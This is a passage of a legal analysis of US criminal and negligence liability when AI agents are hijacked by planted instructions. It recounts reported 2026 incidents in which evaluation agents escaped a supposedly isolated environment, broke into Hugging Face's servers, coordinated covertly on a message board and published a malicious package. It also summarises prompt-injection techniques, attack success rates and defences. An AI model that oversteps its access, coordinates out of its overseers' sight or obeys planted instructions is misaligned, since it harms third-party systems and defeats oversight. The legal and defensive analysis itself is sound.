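The provision in *Morris* was numbered § 1030(a)(5)(A), but that number now belongs to the harmful transmission offence, which expressly requires intent to cause damage. The court's reading is more relevant to today's § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C), neither of which requires it. Suppose an attacker in Case B wants to copy source code and accidentally corrupts the build server. He has a defence to the transmission charge, but *Morris* would help a prosecutor who charged him under (B) or (C).

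Cohen and colleagues noted in August 2026 that no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. With planted instructions, though, the relevant intent is that of the person who wrote them. A prosecutor can prove that intent from the text of the instructions, any effort to hide them, and the address they give for sending the stolen data.

### When the agent refuses

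If the agent ignores the planted text, no intrusion happens, so the attacker cannot be guilty of one under § 2(b). The prosecutor would instead charge an attempt under § 1030(b). Federal courts generally require intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards committing it. Emailing a working instruction to a company's assistant would probably be a substantial step, but keeping a draft on one's own computer would not.

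An attacker who emails planted instructions to an agent can still be guilty of an attempt if a filter blocks the email. The penalty provisions for an attempted harmful transmission also cover the harm the attacker would have caused if he had succeeded. Sending a command to delete a hospital's records can therefore be a serious crime even if the hospital's agent refuses it.

Attempt usually requires a purpose to cause the prohibited result, even when recklessness is enough for the completed crime. Under that rule, an attacker who wanted only to copy source code did not attempt to damage the server. Evidence of an attempt may also be scarce, because a company has little reason to investigate an email that its assistant summarised without incident.

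### Instructions that spread

Planted text can include an instruction to copy the text into every message the agent sends, so that agents at other companies read it too. Such text spreads much like Morris's worm. The companies in between, like the child in *Michael*, pass on something harmful without knowing what it is. An attacker who wrote the instruction to copy the text has little basis for arguing that it spread too far.

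Intent is harder to prove if the text spreads by accident. An agent might quote a malicious bug report in a summary that a supplier's agent then reads. If the attacker meant the report for any agent that read it, the supplier is another victim of the kind he intended. But if he asked for a file that only the first company had, and the supplier's agent opened a different one, the prosecutor might have to rely on transferred intent. It is uncertain whether a court would extend that rule from murder to computer access.

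A person who knowingly exploits the situation can break the chain of causation, unlike an unwitting carrier. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, whom the Court of Appeal quotes in *Field*, wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of responsibility, provided the two are not acting together. Suppose one intruder stole Cline's publishing token, and an unconnected stranger found it and released the unauthorised update. The first intruder would still be responsible for his own break-in, but he would have a good argument that the stranger alone caused the release.

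### Researchers, pranksters and accidental carriers

Security researchers often need to know whether an attack works on a real product. In May 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make that type of product or its users safer.

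A researcher who sends planted text to a company's assistant would probably qualify under the policy's definition if the text only made the assistant add a harmless word to an answer. The definition fits him a little awkwardly because it refers to "accessing a computer", and he may deny having accessed one. But a prosecutor who charged him with unauthorized access could hardly deny that his conduct was access under the policy. A transmission charge doesn't depend on access, but it would fail anyway if the test caused no damage.

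A researcher who leaves the text on a public page takes a greater risk, because he can't control which agents read it or what else they do. Morris also wanted to expose security flaws. He released his worm from MIT to hide its origin, and by the time he tried to send instructions for stopping it, the network was too clogged to deliver them. Collecting real customer files to prove a point would also be hard to describe as avoiding harm. The policy gives a researcher no enforceable rights and doesn't stop a company from suing him.

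Whether a prank shows intent depends more on what its author expected. Khanna opens his article with a sentence telling any AI that reads it to find the article "extremely insightful". An agent that obeys writes a flattering summary, and Khanna obtains nothing. Someone who posts "delete all your files" on a forum as a joke for human readers does not intend damage either, even if an agent takes it literally. The same words look much less like a joke if they are hidden in white text that human readers can't see.

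The wording of the planted instructions can also be evidence of intent. Kilovaty describes an experiment in which researchers got past a model's refusal by adding a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate it. A prankster who includes such a string can't easily claim that he was writing for people. Doing it for amusement is no defence if he meant the agent to open someone's private files. If he also crashes the system by accident, he is in much the same position as Morris.

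If a website owner posts a notice telling AI agents to stop and leave, and a badly designed agent responds by deleting its own working files, the owner did not intend the damage. The offence of recklessly causing damage would require him to have accessed the visitor's computer, and the notice is poor evidence that he meant to. But if the notice tells the agent to erase its memory, the owner does intend damage. Even if he is entitled to refuse the visit, he isn't clearly entitled to destroy the visitor's data.

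An employee may copy a customer's email into a shared file without noticing that it contains instructions in white text. She knows she is passing on the email, but she does not intend any damage or unauthorized access, so she is herself an innocent agent. If she later discovers the instructions and sends them to a competitor to see what its AI agent does, she becomes an attacker.

### Executive Order 14409 and the lack of prosecutions

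On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcement of the CFAA, the wire fraud statute and the law on identity fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1028) against anyone who "utilizes AI" to illegally access or damage a computer. It gives the example of "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

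Someone who hijacks another company's agent is "employing" it if the word means using it, but not if it means hiring or deploying it. The broader phrase "utilizes AI" fits him more clearly, and the order mentions agents only as one example. The wording should matter little in court, because the order sets priorities under existing statutes and cannot create a crime. The order also assumes that the access is illegal, so it doesn't help decide who accessed the computer or whether he had authorization.

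The order could still affect which cases prosecutors pursue. Under Department of Justice policy, they are already supposed to consider whether a case involves a new or expanding area of crime or a novel technique, and planted instructions fit both descriptions.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have been criminally prosecuted for planting instructions in this way. Courts protecting their own proceedings imposed the known penalties. In May 2026 a Brazilian tribunal fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for hiding instructions aimed at the court's AI system, and referred them for discipline, according to Bush and Gray. In the Connecticut case, Judge Spader contrasted Elliott's deliberate conduct with that of a lawyer who had negligently filed citations invented by AI. Spader knew whose filing contained the hidden text, whereas investigators of an attack like the one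 on Cline would first have to find out who wrote the instructions.

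## Criminal exposure of deployers, users and developers who intended nothing

Investigators may never find out who wrote a planted instruction, but they will usually know whose agent followed it. In Case C, it was the firm's agent, so the third company may well want the firm prosecuted. A prosecution under section 1030 would normally fail, because the statute punishes deliberate intrusions and the firm asked only for a price comparison. Charges against the analyst who set the task or the vendor that built the agent would normally fail too, because neither intended an intrusion.

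### Why recklessness is not enough

Two of the damage offences, § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C), apply only to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". A prosecutor need prove only recklessness about the damage under (B), and not even that under (C), but must still prove that the break-in itself was deliberate. Someone who breaks into a computer by mistake therefore commits neither offence, even if damage follows.

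Cohen and colleagues nevertheless think a charge under (B) is plausible. They argue that a company might show reckless disregard of a known risk by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet. That may well be recklessness about damage, but it doesn't show that the company intended the access. They cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia found intent adequately alleged against a carmaker whose remote software update caused unintended damage. But Porsche meant to reach the car's system, while the firm in Case C never meant to reach the third company's customer records.

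A prosecutor could try to describe the firm's intent more broadly, because the firm wanted its agent to visit websites that nobody had listed in advance, and the third company's login page was one of them. But the firm intended the agent to read public pages, not to log in with a stranger's password. Robert Morris did not choose each of his victims either, but he wrote his worm to enter machines on which he had no account.

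Department of Justice policy rules out a charge of access without authorization, expressly including charges under (a)(5)(B) and (C), unless the defendant knew at the time the facts that made his access unauthorized. The same condition applies to exceeding authorized access. A technical barrier can help to prove this knowledge, but in Case C only the agent encountered the login screen, so that screen is almost no evidence of what the analyst knew.

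The policy doesn't govern civil suits. A company suing under § 1030(g) must still prove a violation, though, and that includes the intent.

In Cases A and B the agent acts inside the deployer's own systems, which the deployer is free to enter, so the deployer risks a charge only if the harm spreads. If the attacker's program in Case B ends up in software the deployer ships, the deployer has transmitted harmful code to its customers, but (a)(5)(A) requires intent to cause damage. A manager who discovers the infection and keeps selling the release is much more exposed to a charge, because he knows what each download will do.

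### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did

The closest real comparisons are the 2026 cases in which AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment it thought it had isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards, got online through a service that supplied software packages, and looked for answers to their test. The search led them to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its models on 20 July, about a week after the main intrusion, and announced it the next day.

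The announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and that it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs.

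Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta and Google later disclosed similar intrusions. The FBI had not announced any investigation when he wrote in late September. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have faced criminal charges over any of these incidents.

State officials have been more active, mainly under consumer law. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama opened a consumer protection investigation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and Delaware's justice department served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). US Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry in September and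 called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

California sued OpenAI in November over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI".

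The complaint also accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A hacking charge would instead require proof that someone at OpenAI knowingly and intentionally entered Hugging Face's systems, which would be much harder to show.

### Ohm, Bailey and Kajunju on the missing intent

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that the companies' own accounts of the Hugging Face incident would "read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession, if a reader replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Johnson also reports the opposing view of Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section. Bailey would not look to a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today".

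Ohm's test shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the one element in dispute, intent, which a jury can find in an employee's mind. In OpenAI's records, one agent's written reasoning described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token as "arguably unauthorized". Those words would be powerful evidence of a guilty mind if an employee had written them, but a model generated them, and no one at OpenAI appears to have read them until after the break-in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that whatever an agent "intends" will be hard to attribute to the company.

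Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. After several incidents, he says, another one is at least "knowing". He accepts that applying the CFAA could be complicated.

Knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is breaking in now. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, but nobody concludes that it intends the death. Repeated incidents are good evidence of recklessness or negligence and make ignorance harder to believe, but they don't turn a known risk into intentional access.

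The AI companies told their models to hack, but the targets they had in mind were simulated ones that they were entitled to attack. Similarly, a homeowner who hires a locksmith to test her own front door and gives him the wrong house number has been careless, but she has not tried to burgle her neighbour. The firm in Case C has an even better defence, because it didn't ask for any hacking.

### Companies that act through employees

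Ohm's comparison is also useful because a company can commit a crime through a real employee. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company policy against the conduct is usually no defence.

The rule applies only if an employee is guilty, and an AI agent cannot be that employee if it is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. In Case C, prosecutors would need evidence that, for example, the analyst saw another company's customer records on her screen, realised that the agent had used a password nobody gave her, and told it to fetch the rest because her firm could use them. On those facts, she would have committed the offence herself, and the firm would probably have committed it through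 her. If she had instead secretly arranged the attack with the outsider and sold the records for her own profit, she would be guilty, but the firm probably would not, because she was not acting for its benefit.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes an employee who wanted the real break-ins. A prosecutor might therefore try to prove the company's knowledge by adding together what several employees knew. The First Circuit let jurors do this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The bank could not avoid liability by dividing the information among its employees.

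OpenAI's timeline shows how far this could go. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the package service as a message board and a way through the network, but advised that the test could continue. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it had found. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began four days later.

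If a court let jurors pool all this, they could find that OpenAI knew its agents had got out before and restarted the tests anyway, but not that it knew about the attack on Hugging Face's servers, which had not happened when the tests restarted. Some agents had used leaked Hugging Face tokens in May, but OpenAI's report does not say that any employee noticed at the time.

Other courts have been less willing to pool employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit rejected a jury instruction that allowed pooling. Pooling also makes more sense for facts than for intentions. In Case C, the security team might know that the agent logged in to an outside system, the purchasing department might know that the firm has no account there, and the legal department might have a complaint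 from the victim. Together they know that the access is unauthorized, but none of them has decided to break in, so combining their knowledge doesn't create a guilty intent.

### Companies that prefer not to know

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that wilful blindness could become important when a deployer avoids finding out what its agent does. Under that doctrine, a court treats a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as if he knew it.

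The law firm cites *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court required that a defendant both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

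A careless deployer usually meets neither condition. The firm in Case C may have read that any agent can fall for planted instructions and failed to check its logs, but that is ordinary carelessness. To prove wilful blindness, a prosecutor would need something like a message from a manager who has seen the agent log in to several systems where the firm has no account, suspects break-ins, and orders staff to switch off logging so that nobody can prove them.

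Alston & Bird lists other facts that could weigh against an operator, such as ignoring earlier warnings, disabling safety controls or knowingly giving an agent excessive permissions. Most of these show that the operator took a risk, but they help to prove wilful blindness only if he took it to stay ignorant. OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and Anthropic searched its old records for unreported intrusions, which is close to the opposite of wilful blindness.

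A further obstacle is that wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, while the intrusion offences require intentional access. Prosecutors could use the doctrine to establish that a defendant knew he had no authorization. It is less clear that they could use it to establish that he intended to enter the computer at all, and the Justice Department's policy doesn't address the point.

The doctrine is no easier to apply to vendors. Every vendor knows that attackers will hijack some of its agents, since David C and others have warned that the problem may never go away, but this is general knowledge about the product. A vendor would come closer to criminal liability if it received repeated alerts that one customer's agent was entering other companies' systems and told its staff to stop opening the alerts.

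### Leaving a hijacked agent running

A prosecutor's case against a deployer is strongest once someone there knows what the agent is doing. Suppose the third company in Case C calls the firm to say that the agent is copying the company's records. A manager confirms this but leaves the agent running overnight because the price comparison is due in the morning. From then on, the firm can no longer claim it was unaware. Under the Justice Department's policy, a clear written demand to stop is evidence of awareness, and the Department treats an express withdrawal of permission as ending any authorization the defendant had.

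The manager's lawyer would reply that he did nothing, and courts are reluctant to punish people for doing nothing. The English case *Fagan v. Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969) suggests an answer. A driver rolled onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move. The court upheld his assault conviction because driving onto the foot and staying there were one continuing act, and he formed the intent before it ended. The agent likewise keeps sending requests with the firm's equipment, and the manager can stop it. *Fagan* does not bind American courts, but its reasoning fits this situation well.

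His reasons for leaving it on would matter. If he kept the agent running for ten minutes while the third company's security staff traced the attacker, he would be acting with the victim's consent. If he tried to shut it down and failed, he did not intend the access to continue. A prosecutor needs to show that a person knew the agent was in someone else's system without permission, had the power to stop it, and chose not to.

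Once access is intentional, the deployer is much more exposed to the damage offences. If the agent corrupts the third company's database overnight, the manager could face a charge under (a)(5)(B) or (C) even if he did not want it to delete anything.

The 2026 intrusions don't fit this pattern on the companies' own accounts. When OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, they had traced activity inside OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI does not say they knew of any victim outside it. Letting the test continue looks bad in hindsight, but the responders were not choosing to stay inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, before it had linked them to Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have a far stronger case against a company that carried on testing after receiving proof of an intrusion.

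### The effect of a guilty outsider

Planted instructions come from someone who wants the break-in, whereas no outsider wanted one in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. In principle, this difference does not change the case against the deployer, because each defendant is judged on their own state of mind, and the attacker's guilt neither proves nor rules out the deployer's.

According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and another then wrote "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. If a human intruder had written that message, he would be guilty of a crime, but OpenAI's staff would have had exactly the same knowledge and intent.

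In practice, an attacker's guilt weakens the case against a deployer that knew nothing. The attacker deceived the deployer too, and if he hid the text, he is partly responsible for the deployer's ignorance. If a court decides that the attacker accessed the computer through the agent, the deployer may not have accessed it. Prosecutors also have a more obvious person to pursue. The FBI director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that investigators should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes, and should not punish someone who lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. He was speaking about models, but a company whose agent was hijacked could make a similar argument.

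The position changes if the deployer discovers the attack and lets it continue. Someone can be an accomplice only if another person commits a crime. When instructions are planted, the attacker is that person, whereas in the Hugging Face incident there was apparently nobody to assist. A manager who recognises the attacker's text and leaves the agent running because he wants the theft to succeed could be guilty of aiding it, even if a court decides that only the attacker accessed the computer. Indifference to the theft would not normally be enough.

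Deployers will also benefit from evidence that there was an outsider. Defendants in hacking cases have long blamed unknown intruders. In 2003 an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey of an attack that disrupted the Port of Houston's computers, after he said that someone else had taken control of his machine, although experts found no trace of the program he blamed. The prosecution has to prove intent, so the firm in Case C need not prove that an attacker fooled its agent. But its account will be much easier to believe if it kept the page the agent read, the analyst's request and a record of what the agent did next. Without them, investigators may see only that the firm's software logged in to another company's system with a stolen password and copied its customer list.

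## Negligence of the organisation that deployed the agent

If the third company in Case C sues the firm for negligence, the part of civil law that deals with careless harm, it has to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), that the firm breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law allows compensation for that kind of loss. It does not have to prove that anyone at the firm wanted a break-in.

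Negligence is mostly state law in the US, and it varies by state. No US court appears to have applied it to planted instructions yet, so the closest guidance comes from lawsuits over data breaches. These suggest that a deployer faces a greater risk of liability to people whose data it held, as in Case A, than to a stranger whose system its agent entered.

### Duty to people whose data the deployer held

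Hackers stole the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital operator in Pittsburgh, and used some of that information to file false tax returns. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that UPMC owed those employees a duty of reasonable care. UPMC had required them to hand over the information and then, they alleged, stored it on an internet-connected system without adequate security. The court regarded this as a risk UPMC had created, so the hackers' crime did not cancel the duty.

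In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), by contrast, Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty in Georgia law to protect personal information. A state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet containing the names and Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. Even in Georgia, though, whether a duty exists depends on the relationship between the organisation and the person whose information it holds. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court applying Georgia law let a former employee sue the company after a ransomware attack.

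Case A resembles *McConnell* because the deployer's own system sends the files out, and *Dittman* because a criminal arranged this. The deployer also did more than store the data, because it connected the data to a program that reads strangers' email. A customer or employee whose details were in the mailbox can fairly argue that this created a risk. The argument is weaker for someone who never entrusted anything to the deployer and whose details appeared only in a forwarded message.

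### Duty to a stranger

The law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from criminals, but the firm in Case C did more than stand by. It deployed software that could log in to other people's systems, and it let text from anywhere on the web influence what that software did.

Two California cases suggest that the duty may depend on how dangerous the thing left within a wrongdoer's reach was. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a thief took a car whose owner had left the key in the ignition, and then injured a motorcyclist. The California Supreme Court held that the owner had no duty to the motorcyclist to prevent the theft. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, some young men started an unlocked bulldozer and could not stop it. The same court held that the owners had a duty to guard against this, partly because a runaway bulldozer can do so much harm.

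An agent that can only read public pages is less dangerous than the car. One that can log in anywhere, run commands and work unattended overnight is more like the bulldozer, and a criminal can misuse it remotely. But the bulldozer injured people and wrecked property, whereas the agent in Case C only copies a customer list.

### The economic loss rule

Courts readily award compensation for careless injury to people or damage to property, and for the financial losses that follow from either. They are much more reluctant when the harm is purely financial, which lawyers call the economic loss rule. The rule ends many negligence claims before trial. Claims over data theft are especially vulnerable to it because a thief who copies a file usually leaves the original intact.

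One version of the rule applies to people who could have allocated the risk by contract. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers had stolen data on about 2.4 million payment cards from a grocery chain, and the banks that issued the cards sued the chain for the cost of replacing the cards and refunding customers. The banks had no direct contract with the chain, but they had all joined card networks whose rules set out who pays after a breach. The Seventh Circuit refused to let them also sue in negligence. Five years earlier, in *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems*, the Fifth Circuit had let a similar claim proceed under New Jersey law, because the banks were an identifiable group and might otherwise have had no remedy.

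Pennsylvania's court looked instead at the source of the duty. In *Dittman*, the duty to protect the employees' data did not come from a contract, so the rule did not bar the claim even though the losses were financial. Whether the rule bars a claim in Case A may therefore depend on where the claimant sues.

The other version of the rule protects defendants from claims by an unlimited number of strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove residents out of their neighbourhood for months, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to make the gas company compensate the businesses because it saw no sensible way to decide which ones were close enough to the leak to recover.

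Neither reason for the rule fits Case C well, because the third company never had a chance to bargain with the firm and is one identifiable victim whose own system the agent entered. A court could reasonably allow the claim, but California courts normally require a special relationship before they compensate purely financial loss. Such a relationship can arise when the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant, and the analyst's price comparison was not meant to affect the third company.

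The third company would have a better claim if the agent had damaged something. If it deleted the customer records or made a server unusable, the company could argue that this was property damage, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. In a 2003 insurance dispute involving America Online, the Fourth Circuit held that damage to data and software was not damage to tangible property. If the agent only copied the list, the company may have to pay for the investigation and for notifying its customers, however careless the firm was.

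People suing over Case A must also show that they have lost something. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a mere risk of future harm is not enough to claim damages in federal court. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a former employee sue after a criminal gang posted her data online, because she had already spent time and money protecting herself. A customer whose address was in a leaked mailbox may recover little or nothing if nothing has happened to them since.

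### How often planted instructions succeed

A deployer is not negligent if nobody could have foreseen the risk, but it can hardly use that defence for planted instructions, because researchers and developers now publish how often these attacks succeed. Reported success rates range from zero to more than half, largely because testers measure different things.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a contestant had to make the agent do something harmful, such as putting a backdoor into a program. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final answer to the user also had to show no sign of this. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5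 Pro. One kind of text, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have this information, so the researchers regard the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type. They add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day.

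An attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed, and sending another email takes almost no effort. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got through that model's defences 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reproduced results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a rate of 1.0% for that model and between 24% and 53% for most competitors. But Gray Swan had meanwhile added new attacks to the benchmark and changed some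 of the test conditions, and the rate for Opus 5 was now 4.8%. A deployer that relies on older results may therefore be relying on tests that omit newer attacks.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against attackers that refine their text over many attempts. The safeguards in the last column of this table include software that inspects what the agent reads before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also check what the agent is about to do.

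| Setting | Test | Attacks that succeeded, without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen and mouse | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

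Anthropic calls the stronger coding test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. The attacker succeeded only when a separate safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer therefore needs to know which model answers, which may not be the one named on the product.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from several universities and the company Virtue AI, reported much higher attack success rates for complete agents. The team built simulated versions of more than 50 common services, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and used an automated attacker that optimised its methods for each malicious goal. Attacks by outsiders succeeded 55.7% of the time against the weakest agent framework, Google's ADK, and in about a quarter of tests against the most robust agent, Claude Code.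 Some of these attacks tampered with the agent's tools, which requires more access than sending an email, and these worked better than text planted in the agent's environment. Even so, agents in mail and messaging services were more vulnerable than those handling payments, which counts against the deployer in Case A.

A model's resistance to planted instructions can depend on the job it is given. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that when it operated a graphical interface, an attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. A jury would learn more from tests of an agent set up like the deployer's than from the vendor's best published result.

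### A flaw nobody can fully fix

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to attack the agent built into Atlas, its web browser. In one demonstration, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

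Some later results look more hopeful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts OpenAI's statement with Anthropic's claim that no attack succeeded in 129 browser tests. Schneier still thinks the problem is impossible to solve in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular attacks.

A deployer could quote OpenAI in its defence. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a deployer cannot reasonably be expected to fix a weakness that the developers themselves cannot fix. This is a good argument against a claimant whose only complaint is that the model obeyed the planted text.

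If a claimant complains about what an agent was able to do after it followed planted instructions, it is a poor answer that the flaw cannot be fixed. The deployer chose to give a program with that flaw a mailbox, a password and a way to send things out, even though it did not choose the flaw itself. A haulier that knows its lorries' brakes sometimes fail, and cannot get better brakes, is not free to send them down a steep hill into town. Because the flaw is permanent and well known, the deployer cannot say that it was waiting for a fix, which makes its decision to give the agent wide powers harder to defend.

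A deployer that takes every sensible precaution has not been negligent, even if an attack succeeds. In that case, the victim bears the loss unless somebody else is liable. Negligence law has never guaranteed compensation for every accident, though some people will find this result unfair because the deployer had the benefit of the agent.

### What a careful deployer could have done

The easiest precaution is often to give the agent fewer permissions. An assistant that answers questions about one project does not need to search the whole company's files. OpenAI advises people to keep its agent logged out of websites it does not need and to give it specific tasks. It warns against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for planted text to steer the agent.

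A deployer can also require a person to approve anything that leaves the company. This would stop many attacks in Case A, but only if the person sees everything that is being sent. In EchoLeak, the data left when a program fetched an image, so requiring employees to approve outgoing emails would not have caught it. People also get used to clicking "approve". The approval has to come before the action. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two of the common frameworks frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused.

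The organisation could also keep strangers' text away from powerful tools altogether. For example, a model with no tools could read incoming emails and pass only a date and an amount to the agent that makes payments. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs like this because training models to resist attacks is not enough, and Chen and colleagues reached a similar view about defences written into an agent's instructions. However, an assistant is less useful if it cannot act on what it reads, which is often why organisations buy one.

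In Case C, the firm could have limited the agent to a list of suppliers' websites or stopped it from entering any password that the firm had not issued. Either measure would probably have prevented the break-in without making a price comparison much harder.

A deployer may be negligent even if nobody else in its industry takes these precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. The tugs' owner pointed out that few other owners had yet installed receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

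### Working out whether a precaution was worth its cost

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where a barge had broken loose and sunk while the man responsible for it was away. He wrote that an owner is careless not to take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution only reduces the risk, the sensible comparison is between its burden and the reduction in expected loss. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it helps show what the lawyers are arguing about.

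Suppose an agent reads 200,000 messages from outsiders a year and one in 50,000 carries planted instructions, which makes four attacks a year. (All figures here are invented.) If 5% of attacks succeed, the deployer can expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. An approval step that costs $100,000 a year would cut the success rate to 0.5%, reducing the expected number of successful attacks to 0.02 a year.

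| | Each success costs $2 million | Each success costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the approval step | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| Reduction in expected loss | $360,000 | $54,000 |
| Yearly cost of the step | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Leaving it out | Careless | Not careless |

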